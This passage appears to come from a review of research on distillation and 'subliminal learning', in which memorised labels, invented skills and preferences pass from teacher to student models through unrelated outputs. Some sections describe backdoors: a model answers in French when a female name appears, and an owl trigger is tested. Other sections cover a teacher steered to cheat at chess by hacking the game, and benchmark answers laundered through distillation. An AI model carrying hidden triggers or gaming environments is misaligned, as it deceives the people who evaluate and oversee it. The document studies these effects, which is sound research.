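Most networks are too complicated for the student to solve equations, so it has to learn from soft labels by gradient descent. How well this works depends on the temperature, the number each logit is divided by before softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

If the logits are 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. At 0.1, the top probability is within a trillionth of 1, so the soft label is practically a plain label. At 10, the probabilities are about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, and the student has to get all three logits right to match them. At extremely high temperatures, the probabilities are nearly equal. In exact arithmetic, the differences between logits could be recovered at any of these temperatures, but gradient descent hardly responds to differences that barely affect the loss.

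Behrens and Zdeborová tested the effect of temperature on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They trained a one-layer transformer, the teacher, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Networks like this first memorise their training sums and only much later learn the general rule. The researchers could therefore stop a teacher early, when it had memorised its 3,830 training sums but got few others right.

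At a temperature of 10, students of a teacher that had memorised a list of sums without learning the rule did better on held-out sums from that list than on sums the teacher had never seen. When students saw enough of the list, they got all of its held-out sums right. But on sums outside the list they did as badly as their teacher, even after training five times as long. They had learned the facts without the rule, which is the opposite of what one would expect if facts were always harder to pass on than rules.

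At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher had little effect. Given enough sums, the students learned the rule themselves and outperformed a teacher that had only memorised answers. At high temperatures, students copied the teacher's function more closely, including a memorising teacher's failures on sums it hadn't seen. This helped when the teacher had already learned the rule, because its students then learned it faster and from fewer sums.

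A student could in principle get some held-out sums right by partly learning the rule for addition. That would help equally with sums outside the list, so the evidence of leaked memories is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### A sudden jump to 100%

Recovery can be abrupt in networks with a hidden layer, but it can also be gradual. Behrens and Zdeborová used networks with 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 units and 100 classes, with random inputs and labels. When the teacher had memorised 25,000 labels, students did steadily better on the held-out part of the list as they saw more of the rest.

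With 100,000 labels, the students began to fail even on the examples they trained on, because they couldn't memorise that many soft labels. Once they trained on a large enough share of the data, their accuracy jumped to 100% on both the training and the held-out examples.

The jump also happened within a single training run. The accuracy of a student trained on 65% of the 100,000 examples levelled off at first, then the student suddenly got everything right. The researchers compared it with a control student whose soft labels they had shuffled among examples of the same class, so each label still indicated the right class but its smaller probabilities came from a different example. Just before the jump, the two students were about equally accurate on their training examples, so the normal student had gained little from the smaller probabilities until then.

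Behrens and Zdeborová infer that the student can either memorise the soft labels one by one, which leaks a little information about the held-out examples, or match the teacher's whole function, which reveals all of them.

Among students that hadn't matched the teacher's function, those with fewer hidden units generally got more held-out labels right, because they had less room to memorise soft labels individually.

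Having enough equations doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right solution straight away in these networks. The student above had 6.5 million logits to learn from (65,000 examples with 100 each), more than enough information for a network with only about 550,000 weights, but it still spent the early part of its training memorising.

The smallest probabilities mattered. When the researchers set just the lowest of the 100 entries in each soft label to zero, students that would otherwise have matched the teacher did much worse. In another test, a student trained without any examples of one class still recognised most held-out examples of that class. This resembles Hinton and colleagues' student that had never seen a 3, but the result is more surprising here because members of a random class have nothing in common except their label. When the researchers instead kept the examples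 but zeroed that class's entry in the soft labels of all other examples, accuracy on the class collapsed.

These deletions may make the leak look somewhat more fragile than it is, because replacing an entry with zero removes the teacher's value and also gives the student a false one to copy. Leaving the entry out of the loss would be a cleaner test.

### Random sequences in GPT-2

Behrens and Zdeborová also tried a pretrained language model, GPT-2, with a classifier in place of its usual output. The teacher learned 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for some of these sequences.

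| Share of the list the student saw | Accuracy on the held-out part |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| (Guessing) | 0.1% |

The last student correctly classified 65.2% of 1,200 held-out sequences among 1,000 classes, which requires at least 6,600 bits of information about their labels. The eight passwords in Roger's tests contained only 976 random bits and didn't pass to his students at all, so the amount of information can't be what stopped them. However, his students copied the teacher's answers to unrelated requests.

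No student recovered the whole list under any of the settings tested. The 2025 version of the paper has a placeholder where the teacher's accuracy should be, so it's unclear how close the students came to the best possible score.

It is unclear why so much leaked. The student that saw 80% of the list had only 4.8 million logits to copy, too few to determine the weights of even the smallest GPT-2, which has over 100 million. Teacher and student both started from a pretrained model, which may have left far fewer plausible ways to change the weights. Training students from a different pretrained model would test this.

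Verbatim text may be harder to pass on. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student memorised 706 examples from its distillation data, but only four when those examples were removed.

### Would noise inputs be enough?

The students in these experiments had two advantages over the digit student. They copied the class outputs, which directly express the memorised labels, and their inputs were the same kind as the held-out ones.

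In the linear model, the student doesn't need the similar inputs. Any 1,000 independent inputs give it 1,000 independent equations, so it could copy the teacher's class logit on pure noise, solve for the weights and get all 1,500 labels right without having seen any entry on the list.

Some evidence suggests that real networks also leak information through unrelated inputs. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) could tell from a student which examples its teacher had trained on, even when none of those examples were among the inputs used to teach the student. This is a much smaller leak than leaking a label, since it only shows whether the teacher trained on an example.

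Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, came closer to the test needed here. They trained a teacher, a small two-layer version of the language model BERT, on the answers to GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The teacher scored 95% with no real ability to answer such questions. A student then learned to copy the scores the teacher gave to each answer option on a separate set of medical questions, and it got 73.9% on GPQA. The same kind of model got 25.8% without a teacher trained on the GPQA answers, about the same as guessing.

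Mansurov and colleagues then replaced the medical questions and their answer options with random characters. The student still got 49.0% on GPQA. This was a single run, but with about 200 questions and a 25% chance of guessing each one correctly, luck can't explain that score. When every question and option consisted only of the letter "a", the student got 28.7%. That is close enough to 25% to be luck, though they count it as a leak too.

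Such large leaks may be unusual. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* tested eight classification benchmarks and found that leaked test answers raised students' scores by a statistically significant amount on only two. The effect grew when the researchers made the test data less like the training data.

### Would auxiliary outputs be enough?

In a purely linear model, the teacher's auxiliary outputs would be the same whichever labels it had memorised, so they would reveal nothing about those labels. Each output has its own row of weights and there are no hidden layers, so training the class row leaves the auxiliary row unchanged. In the formula from Li and colleagues, class and auxiliary outputs can affect each other only through a shared body, which this model lacks.

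Adding even a linear body changes the answer completely. Go back to the network from the two-pixel example, with hidden activity $Wx$, a fixed class head $w_z$ and a fixed auxiliary head $w_h$. Give it 1,000 inputs and let $W$ start at zero. As before, training on any list of labels changes $W$ by $w_z s^\top$, where $s$ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The teacher's outputs are then

$$\text{class: } \lVert w_z \rVert^2\,(s \cdot x), \qquad \text{auxiliary: } (w_h \cdot w_z)\,(s \cdot x)$$

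Training can make $s$ any combination of the inputs, so this teacher can memorise the same 1,500 random labels as the linear model. Now let a student with the same start match the single auxiliary output on 1,000 independent noise inputs. Its class output becomes

$$\frac{(w_z \cdot w_h)^2}{\lVert w_h \rVert^2}\,(s \cdot x)$$

This is the teacher's class output multiplied by a positive number (unless the heads are exactly at right angles), so its sign matches the teacher's on every input. The student has therefore learned all 1,500 facts by copying one meaningless output on noise. The calculation is the same whether $s$ came from a rule or from coin flips.

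The real digit network differs in ways that would hurt facts more than rules. Its weights start at random values instead of zero, and a single auxiliary output passes on only about 1/256 of the teacher's signal, which the student's starting output can easily drown out. The signal for a new image of a 7 stands out better because thousands of similar training images all push $s \cdot x$ the same way. For a memorised random input, only that input's own contribution reliably pushes the right way, and the other 1,499 act like noise that the teacher's training had to balance carefully.

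Having more classes is another difficulty. Two-way labels need only one direction in the hidden layer of this linear network, however many labels there are, but ten-way labels can need up to ten. *zroe1's shortform* informally estimates that each auxiliary output adds one new direction. This is exact for a linear body, so three outputs would mix up the ten classes. A digit classifier can still get many answers right despite some mixing.

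Memorised facts may leak even when the student doesn't copy class outputs. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* reports that memorised random labels also leaked to students trained on similarities between the teacher's internal representations of different inputs. These similarities don't name any class, but they describe the hidden layer much more directly than three random mixtures of its activity would.

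### The missing test

A proper test needs an arbitrary label for each image, whereas Madl's scrambled digit names applied to whole classes. The test could keep the digit network and start the teacher and student from the same weights, but replace the digits with 1,000 images of random pixels, each given one of ten labels at random. The teacher would train until it labelled all 1,000 correctly, with its class head frozen so that the head still matched the student's. The student would train to copy the teacher's auxiliary outputs on fresh noise, then be tested on the 1,000 images. Guessing would get about 100 right, with a standard deviation of about 10, so even 130 would be good evidence of a leak.

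The researchers should train a second teacher from the same starting weights on the same images, with new random labels. If memorised facts leak between networks, each student should agree more with its own teacher's labels than with the other teacher's. That result would rule out the possibility that the starting weights happened to favour some of the right answers.

If the student failed to learn the memorised labels, the cause might be how far the teacher had moved from its starting weights. Memorising random labels probably moves a teacher further than learning digits does, and Zhang and Chen found that students learn less from teachers that have moved too far. Training a student from a digit teacher that had moved equally far would show whether distance was the cause. Training another student on the class outputs for the same noise would also help. If that student learned the labels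 and the auxiliary student didn't, the noise inputs couldn't be the problem.

An experiment should widely vary both the number of labels and the number of auxiliary outputs. Kitkana and Arora's students got only 120,000 independent numbers, too few to determine the teacher's weights, so with their setup a long list of facts would be unlikely to transfer in full. A short list might, and a long one might too if the experiment used 500 outputs and a million noise inputs per epoch, as Brockers and colleagues did. Success with only a few outputs would be more informative, though, because 500 outputs reveal the teacher's whole last hidden layer.

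## Do new skills pass through unrelated outputs in language models?

A pretrained language model can learn part of a new skill by copying a teacher's outputs on unrelated text. Dubiński and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with a skill they had invented, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The student learned the skill only roughly, and only when it copied the teacher's exact probabilities. In a second experiment, a student got better at counting letters by training only on the teacher's written answers to unrelated questions.

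### An invented skill

Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a skill they certainly lack, and further training may only bring out an ability they already had. To avoid this problem, Dubiński and colleagues used a small neural network whose weights they drew at random and never trained. It takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50, passes them through two hidden layers of 16 units each, and returns four whole numbers. For example, it turns −4, −16, −3, 25 into 5, 6, −3, 3. This network is separate from the teacher and the student. Its 420 weights define an arbitrary function, and the skill is to predict the function's outputs for new inputs.

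The teacher was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with openly available weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples for five epochs. They used LoRA, which changes weights only by adding small low-rank matrices, and applied it only to the attention layers, the parts of the model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They then measured how well the teacher predicted the function on 3,000 new inputs, using

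$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the predictions}}{\text{variance of the correct outputs}}$$

The variance is the mean squared error from always giving the average correct output, so doing that scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1. The teacher scored 0.56 after one epoch and 0.92 after five.

Next, the teacher added more words to 250,000 three-word lists and answered 10,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The researchers removed every example that contained a digit or a word from the prompt they had used to teach the function.

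The student was a fresh copy of the original model. It trained by logit distillation, learning to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment) at each position. The researchers kept only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, removed any digits, number words such as "seven" and sign words such as "minus", and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

This is close to the digit experiment. The number tokens correspond to the class outputs, because the student needs them in the test but never copies them. The remaining word tokens correspond to the auxiliary outputs, though unlike those they have a meaning. Attention-only LoRA also leaves the final layer unchanged, so teacher and student use the same weights to turn their internal activity into tokens. Brockers and colleagues had found that digit networks need this kind of match.

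| Prediction method | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| Student, copying probabilities | 3.73 | 0.38 |
| Linear formula | 4.48 | 0.27 |
| Always the average answer | 5.46 | 0.00 |
| Student, trained on sampled text | 5.88 | 0.00 |

The linear formula, fitted to the teacher's training examples, predicts each output as a weighted sum of the four inputs plus a constant. With so many examples, hardly any other linear formula could do better, so a student that scores 0.38 must also have learned some of the function's curvature. The student learned the answer format too. All 3,000 of its answers were four whole numbers separated by commas, while the original model used this format only three times.

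The score of 0.38 is the best of three. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random functions, and those students scored 0.25 and 0.21, slightly below the linear formulas for their functions. The average across the three functions is 0.28, against 0.93 for the teachers, and is a fairer summary than 0.38.

The two weaker students still learned something new. Pretraining could not have taught them these particular functions, so even an R² of 0.21 on new inputs must come from the teacher. Each student also beat its linear formula on at least one of the four outputs, although the formulas were fitted to 50,000 correct answers and the students saw none. This suggests that these students, too, had learned some curvature.

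### Exact probabilities and sampled text

When the student trained on the teacher's sampled text instead of the teacher's probabilities, the student's R² was 0.00, though it still gave every answer in the right format. So the student learned from the sampled text to reply with four numbers, but learned little or nothing about which numbers to give.

Sampled text is a much noisier signal. Suppose that learning the function raised the teacher's probability of continuing a certain list with "river" from 10% to 10.1%. A student that copies probabilities gets the figure of 10.1% directly. A student that trains on samples gets a single word, which is "river" about one time in ten either way. The random error in a frequency after $n$ samples is about

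$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n}}$$

and it takes 90,000 samples from the same list to bring this down to 0.1 percentage points, the size of the change. Students can combine weak evidence from many different lists, which is why training on sampled text can work at all.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* makes a similar distinction for preferences. It argues that we should expect a student to acquire a teacher's traits when it copies the teacher's full probabilities, but that transfer through sampled text needs explaining. It traces most of the effect in sampled text to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the transfer. Learning a random function may seldom change the teacher's most likely word, in which case sampled text would contain few such positions,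 but nobody seems to have counted them for a skill.

An R² of zero doesn't quite prove that the sampled-text student learned nothing about the function. If a student's answers have the right average, $s$ times the spread of the correct answers, and a correlation of $r$ with them, then

$$R^2 = 2rs - s^2$$

Answers that vary but are unrelated to the truth therefore score below zero. A student could score zero by giving nearly the same answer every time, or by giving varied answers that are slightly right, and the correlation between its answers and the truth would distinguish these cases.

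The result is evidence that a skill can pass through unrelated outputs, even though the transfer required exact probabilities. Probabilities are outputs just as text is, and the digit student also copied exact values. The result is much weaker evidence that a model could learn a new skill by training on a published file of text.

### Counting letters

Letter counting did pass through sampled text. In each question, the model sees 11 to 13 uncommon English words and has to answer immediately with the number of times a certain letter occurs in them. Dubiński and colleagues made every count from 0 to 10 equally common among the 3,300 test questions, so always giving the same number would score 9.1%. The original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 27.3%, so it had some ability but not much.

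After fine-tuning on 39,600 counting questions, the teacher scored 97.6%. It then answered 11,000 Alpaca instructions, from which the researchers had removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers scored 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%, so training on Alpaca answers doesn't by itself improve counting.

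The student learned more than how to give short, tidy answers like its teacher's. When the researchers told the original model in a system prompt to reply with a single integer, it barely improved, so untidy answers weren't what held it back.

The student did better when the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both models. The teacher scored slightly lower, at 95.2%, but the student reached 59.8%. This closed nearly half of the gap between the original model and the teacher, compared with about a quarter in the first version.

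The skill didn't pass from the Qwen teacher to a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which scored 9.8% before training on the teacher's answers and 9.5% after. A model would score about the same by always giving the same answer, so Nemotron, unlike the Qwen student, had no ability to build on. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

A lack of initial ability probably doesn't explain Nemotron's failure, because students improved when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model that began at 10%. The teacher reached 93%, and students with the same base model did better than the controls after training on its Alpaca answers. The students gained about equally at every LoRA rank from 1 to 128. When all weights were trained, the gain was about half as large.

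This independent replication makes letter counting look less like a dormant ability, because a model that scores no better than it would by always giving the same answer has little visible skill to amplify. But the model does have information about spelling and counting, so the case is less clear-cut than it would be with an invented function.

### Would a prompt do as well?

A single instruction can make a model fond of owls. If an instruction could also produce these skills, someone who claims that only dispositions pass could argue that the students had learned only when to use abilities they already had.

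Dubiński and colleagues tried a range of system prompts on the original model. With the best one for letter counting, an instruction to scan the text character by character and keep a silent tally, accuracy rose only to 29.8%. A warning that the true count is usually higher than it seems did no better, and worked examples made the model worse.

For the random function, always giving the average answer produced an average error of 5.46. A prompt that described the task and the answer format had an error of 28.62, and describing the small network's architecture cut this to 12.30. Worked examples helped more, with an error of 6.05 for eight examples and 5.59 for 128, but this was still worse than always giving the average. The student's error was 3.73.

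The failure on the random function isn't surprising, since the teacher needed 50,000 examples and the longest prompt had 128. The prompts also didn't list the 420 weights, although a model that had to answer at once could hardly have used them. The letter-counting result is more informative, because the instructions were complete and the model still couldn't follow them without writing anything down. The student did somewhat better under the same restriction, so training had changed what it could do in a single step.

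### Would a steering vector do as well?

A steering vector is a harder test because researchers can optimise it for the task. Blank and colleagues had argued that subliminal learning in language models mostly amounts to learning one such vector, so Dubiński and colleagues searched for the best vector for each skill. They added it at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and adjusted its 2,048 numbers by gradient descent on labelled examples of the task. The student had no such examples, so this comparison favours the vector.

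On the random function, the vector did as well as the student, with an R² of 0.39. It did worse when the researchers changed how the inputs looked:

| Inputs | Teacher | Student | Steering vector | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in training | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| The same numbers plus 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Whole numbers spelled out as words | 0.49 | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.27 |

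The second row mostly tests how the model handles a change in notation, although Dubiński and colleagues describe it as a test on points between the training points. Adding 0.5 moves each input by half a percent of its range, which hardly changes the function's value. But the model has to process numbers such as 3.5, and its teacher trained only on whole numbers such as 3. The linear formula uses the numeric values directly, so the new notation doesn't affect it.

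The student and the teacher both keep about 76% of their R² when the inputs gain a decimal, while the vector keeps 28%. With spelled-out numbers, the teacher keeps 53% and the student 42%. The student seems to have a weak copy of the teacher's way of computing the function, including some of its ability to handle unfamiliar notation.

The best vector for letter counting reached 48.8%, more than the first student (44.1%) but less than the attention-only student (59.8%). The researchers also tested counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher's training had never included. The attention-only student got 11.1% of these right and the vector got none. The student had begun to give answers above 10, but its score doesn't show that it could count that high. If those five counts were equally common, as the counts in the main test were, always answering 12 would score 20%.

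The best single vector the researchers found doesn't fully explain either student. Each student's change could still be mostly a vector, because a vector fitted to labelled examples may differ from one a student acquires by copying. Undoing the average shift in these students' activity, as Blank and colleagues did with their students, would test this properly.

The way researchers change the teacher may also matter. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers don't. That conflicts with the account of Blank and colleagues, who studied mostly prompted teachers. In the skill experiments, researchers changed the teachers' weights instead. But fine-tuning the teacher can't fully explain what the vectors missed, because Blank and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to prefer an animal,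 and the preference still passed mostly as one vector.

The vector worked surprisingly well on familiar inputs. The researchers added the same 2,048 numbers for every question, and the model went from almost never giving a valid answer to predicting an arbitrary function better than a linear formula did. In the digit network, adding a constant to the last hidden layer could only shift the ten class outputs by fixed amounts. In a language model, many more layers come after the vector and process it together with the question, so its effect can differ from one question to the next. Whether a steering vector can reproduce something a model has learned is therefore a poor test of whether it is a mere disposition.

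### Answering in French after a female name

Dubiński and colleagues next experimented with a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The training data had 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name. The three teachers they trained answered in French, on average, to 95.5% of prompts with female names from the training data, 95.1% of prompts with new female names, and no prompts with a male name or no name.

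Each teacher then continued lists of numbers. To select the answers most characteristic of the teacher, the researchers kept the half whose probability fine-tuning had raised most, which left about 90,000. The students learned to copy the teachers' probabilities on these answers, restricted to the 29 tokens that occur in valid number lists. Their training data contained no names or French words.

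After 16 epochs, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a female name from the teacher's training, 20.2% of the time when it contained a female name the teacher hadn't trained on, and 17.3% of the time with a new style of prompt. They never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name.

The gap between the first two figures is small, so the students evidently learned a rule about female names as a category rather than a list of names. A student that had learned a list would have answered in French after the names on it and in English after the others. At most 3.3 of the 23.5 percentage points, about a seventh of the effect, could depend on having the right names. Even that gap may be partly due to chance, because with 400 questions per student in each condition, it is only about twice the expected random error in a difference between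 two averages, although it had the same direction in all three students.

This means the student had less to memorize. The original model could already write French and tell which names are usually female. Only the connection between the two was new, and a single connection takes much less information than a list of names. The student still learned more than a simple disposition, because if it had only become more likely to write French, it would have done so after male names too.

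In an earlier attempt, described in *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, a teacher based on Llama 3.1 8B learned to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango". Students trained on its answers to ordinary prompts mentioned owls more often, but the word "mango" made no special difference. The teacher had also talked openly about owls in some of its answers to ordinary prompts, before the filter removed them. The French teachers never used French in tests when given a male name or no name, so their students had a clearer condition to learn.

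How often the students followed the French rule varied a lot between runs. The three students answered in French after 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with familiar female names, so the average depends heavily on one student.

The skill also passed through sampled text, but that took 4.5 million number lists. The student trained on them answered in French after 8.5% of prompts with familiar female names, 8.2% of those with new ones, and none of the other prompts. (Two checkpoints earlier, the rate for familiar names had been 17.0%.) It began to use French only after about 3.4 million examples. The data set was 50 times as large as the one for logit distillation, but the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the earlier students went through their 90,000 lists 16 times and this student had a different LoRA setup and a different teacher.

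That teacher was the original model with a steering vector added. One constant vector can therefore make a model answer in French after female names and in English after all others, so the students' learning a conditional rule doesn't count against the steering-vector account. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) later passed on a similar rule through sampled number lists, but the student's training prompts included the name that triggered the rule.

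### How much depends on the training setup?

Small changes in the setup can keep students from learning the French rule. When Dubiński and colleagues applied LoRA of the same rank to all the main layers instead of only the attention layers, the students answered in French at most 1% of the time. Raising the student's rank to 32 didn't help, while lowering the rank to 1 in both models brought the figure up to 3.5%. The researchers suggest that the rule passes less well when the student has more trainable weights.

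Feng and colleagues also repeated this experiment with one new teacher, tuning the learning rate separately for each setup. Students learned the rule best at ranks from 3 to 8, less well from rank 32 upwards, and not at all when every weight could change. The student that failed had matched its teacher's probabilities on number lists as closely as the others had, so close copying was not evidence of transfer, as in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment.

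Feng and colleagues also limited the teachers' weight changes to fewer directions to see how many each trait needed. The counting teacher kept most of its improvement with two directions in each part of the model that LoRA had changed. The French teacher kept nearly all its French answers with one direction, but needed about three to preserve the strength of its preference for French over English after female names. They infer that restricting a student helps until it has fewer directions than the trait needs. Because they had only one teacher for each trait, they can't tell whether the best rank for a student depends on the trait or on the rank of the teacher's LoRA.

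If they are right, these abilities are fairly simple changes to a pretrained model, even though no prompt could produce them. This supports the earlier conjecture that something passes because it is simple, more than because it is a disposition. Feng and colleagues didn't test the random function, which would be a better test because it contains 420 arbitrary numbers.

### What is left of the claim about language models?

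The random-function result refutes the claim that pretrained language models can acquire only dispositions from unrelated outputs. The student could predict an arbitrary function on new inputs, which is a skill in the sense used here, and it can't have had that skill before. Even partial learning is enough to refute the claim, which implies that the student should have learned nothing about the function.

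A weaker claim, that dispositions pass more easily than new skills, still looks plausible. Dubiński and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. This teacher won 90.6% of its games. Three students trained to copy its probabilities on 100,000 number lists then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games, and students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3%. Cheating at chess takes some ability, but the original model could already do it, so the students mainly gained a greater readiness to cheat.

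The letter-counting student, which had some ability at the start, also recovered more of its teacher's skill than a typical random-function student did, and it learned from sampled text. These comparisons are rough because the models, data and scores differ. Dubiński and colleagues say they don't know why some traits passed strongly and others weakly.

Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't offer general rules about when it happens. None of their students matched its teacher. The tasks are artificial, and they point out that restricting LoRA to the attention layers isn't standard practice, although copying probabilities is a realistic way to distil a model. Companies would probably use larger and more varied data sets, which might overlap in meaning with the trait. They think this could strengthen the transfer, but didn't test it.

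Feng and colleagues repeated two of the experiments and got the same basic results. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the random-function experiment, so the evidence that a language model can learn a wholly new skill this way comes from three student models trained by one research group.

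## How far does the digit result carry over to facts in language models?

The digit result helps explain how preferences and simple rules pass between language models, but it is weak evidence that facts do. Nobody appears to have trained a list of arbitrary facts into a language model's weights and then tested whether a student picks them up from unrelated text. For now, the argument about facts depends on how similar the two settings are, and they differ in several ways:

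| | Digit network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Separate heads for digits and auxiliary outputs | One vocabulary head for all words |
| Training inputs | Fresh random pixels, as many as needed | A limited collection of text |
| What the student copies | Exact output values | Exact probabilities, or only sampled words |
| Weights that training changes | All except the class head | Usually a LoRA, sometimes everything |
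| What the teacher learned | One rule with ten answers | For facts, many separate associations |

The single vocabulary head probably makes transfer easier, but most of the other differences make it harder. Facts involve many separate associations, a problem that doesn't arise with preferences.

### Does a large vocabulary remove the bottleneck?

A digit student that copies three auxiliary outputs gets only three mixtures of the teacher's hidden activity. Li and colleagues argue that language models don't have this limit. Their vocabularies contain 32,000 to over 128,000 words and word fragments, while the last hidden layer typically has 4,096 or 8,192 units, so a student that copies a probability for every vocabulary entry gets more numbers than there are hidden units. In Li and colleagues' formula, the factor $W_A^\top W_A$ becomes roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, so no part of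 the hidden layer is lost.

The count is right, but the conclusion is too strong. The factor is close to the identity only if the rows of the output matrix point in random directions. In real models, related words have similar rows, so some directions in the hidden layer affect the output much more than others. A student that copies only the 32 most likely words also gets far fewer numbers, and one that trains on sampled words gets no probabilities.

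The more serious problem is that the output head is only one factor in the formula. Suppose that it really is perfect. After one teacher step on a question and one student step on an unrelated text, the student's outputs on the question change by approximately

$$-c\,\eta_S\,\eta_T\; W K K^\top W^\top\, \nabla \ell$$

where $W$ is the vocabulary head, $c$ is a positive constant and $K$ is the feature kernel, now linking the text to the question. If the text and the question depend on different weights, $K$ is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing about the question, however large its vocabulary is.

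A simple linear picture shows why this is worse for facts. Take one weight matrix in the model's body, and suppose the teacher stores a preference by adding the same vector $v$ to the matrix's output on every input. To store $n$ facts, it instead changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, k_i^\top$$

where $k_i$ is the activity that question $i$ produces, scaled to length one, and $v_i$ is the change that leads to its answer. On an unrelated text with activity $x$, also of length one, the preference still appears at full strength. Fact $i$ appears only as $v_i\,(k_i \cdot x)$. For random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the width of Qwen2.5-7B, $k_i \cdot x$ is typically about 1/60. If the observations are noisy, the student needs about 3,600 times as many of them to measure one fact as accurately as the preference, and it also has to separate that fact from all the others.

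In this picture, exact outputs for 3,584 independent inputs would reveal the whole matrix, including every fact stored in it. However, the inputs have to cover the directions that the questions use. Random pixels cover every direction in pixel space, but number lists may never produce activity like that of a geography question. If a question's activity is at right angles to that of every training text, the student learns nothing about the answer, even from exact outputs.

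Li and colleagues' own language-model experiments transferred a preference for cats, so they don't test whether facts would transfer. The preference still transferred when the student could match only two to five of the teacher's 3,584 coordinates, which suggests it is a very simple change to the model. There is no reason to expect that learning a list of unrelated facts would be as simple a change.

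Li and colleagues also compared different kinds of text. Students named the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after training on responses to random words, and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions. They interpret this as the language-model version of the advantage of noise, in which less structured inputs probe more of the model. However, the medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, so repetition, rather than the subject, may explain the low score. The number prompts also have nearly the same format every time, so they are an odd example of varied input.

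### Unrelated words as auxiliary outputs

Brockers and colleagues argue more cautiously that the digit result may carry over. They expect the words in the training data to act as the auxiliary head and the words that express the trait to act as the class head. This would work if the vocabulary matrix reads different concepts from the hidden layer more or less independently. Transfer should then depend mainly on whether teacher and student have compatible output layers, even if their hidden layers differ. Language models may need a closer match than digit networks, they add, because the two groups of words are only implicitly separated.

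Madl found that output layers do matter in this way, but that the groups of words are less separate than the analogy suggests. Madl fine-tuned a teacher to favour a single token, such as "seven" or a brand name, then trained a student to copy the teacher's probabilities on random text, leaving that token out of the loss. The student still learned to produce the word. For ten brand names, its average probability of producing the name in new contexts rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times the original value.

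The preference passes through neighbouring words, meaning words whose rows in the output matrix point in similar directions. The neighbours of "seven" include "six", "eight" and "nine". Copying the teacher's raised probabilities for these words moves the student's hidden activity in a direction that also raises "seven". Two experiments support this explanation:

- In one test, leaving out the 100 nearest neighbours as well as the word itself cut its final probability from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out random words of similar frequency made no difference.
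- Madl also trained students without any teacher that favoured the word. Artificially raising the probabilities of its neighbours was enough to give students a weaker version of the preference.

This resembles what happened in the two-pixel network, where copying an output with weights $w_h$ changed another output in proportion to the overlap $w_z \cdot w_h$. In the digit network, these overlaps come from the random starting weights, so teacher and student need the same heads. Language models get their overlaps from training on human text, and separately trained models end up with similar ones. Madl compared Pythia-410M with a model trained separately on a deduplicated version of the same data, and found that about 80% of a token's 40 nearest neighbours were the same in both.

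The student doesn't need the teacher's starting weights. A teacher based on Pythia passed its favourite words to RedPajama-3B, a larger model with the same tokenizer but a separate pretraining run. The words reached an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student based on the same model as the teacher. This supports Brockers and colleagues' view that compatible output layers can matter more than similar hidden layers.

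Tang and colleagues also found that much of a preference can pass through words related to it. Their students copied the probabilities that a teacher that preferred bears gave to its ten most likely tokens at each position, on text that didn't mention bears. Removing 43 tokens for animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. Some of the preference still passed between copies of one model, but almost none passed from a model of 160 million parameters to one of 410 million. So filtering the text doesn't necessarily remove the trait from the probabilities the student copies, and transfer between different models may partly depend on related words.

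### Is a leaked name a fact?

Madl's student learned something like a one-word password, in the narrow sense that the choice of name is arbitrary and picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits.

But a fact connects a particular question to a particular answer, and the student learned to produce the name in general. It named the brand in response to all 28 neutral prompts that Madl tried. A student that gave the same answer to every question would get only one right. For number and animal words, a single direction in the hidden layer explained 99.5% of the variation in how much other tokens' scores rose. This is closer to adding a steering vector than to learning a fact.

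Longer names transfer less well. When Madl left every token of a multi-token name out of the loss, only the first token became more likely, and the student didn't get better at completing the name. This may partly explain why Roger's passwords didn't transfer, since a 32-character password takes many tokens. But he also kept the passwords in the teacher's prompt rather than its weights.

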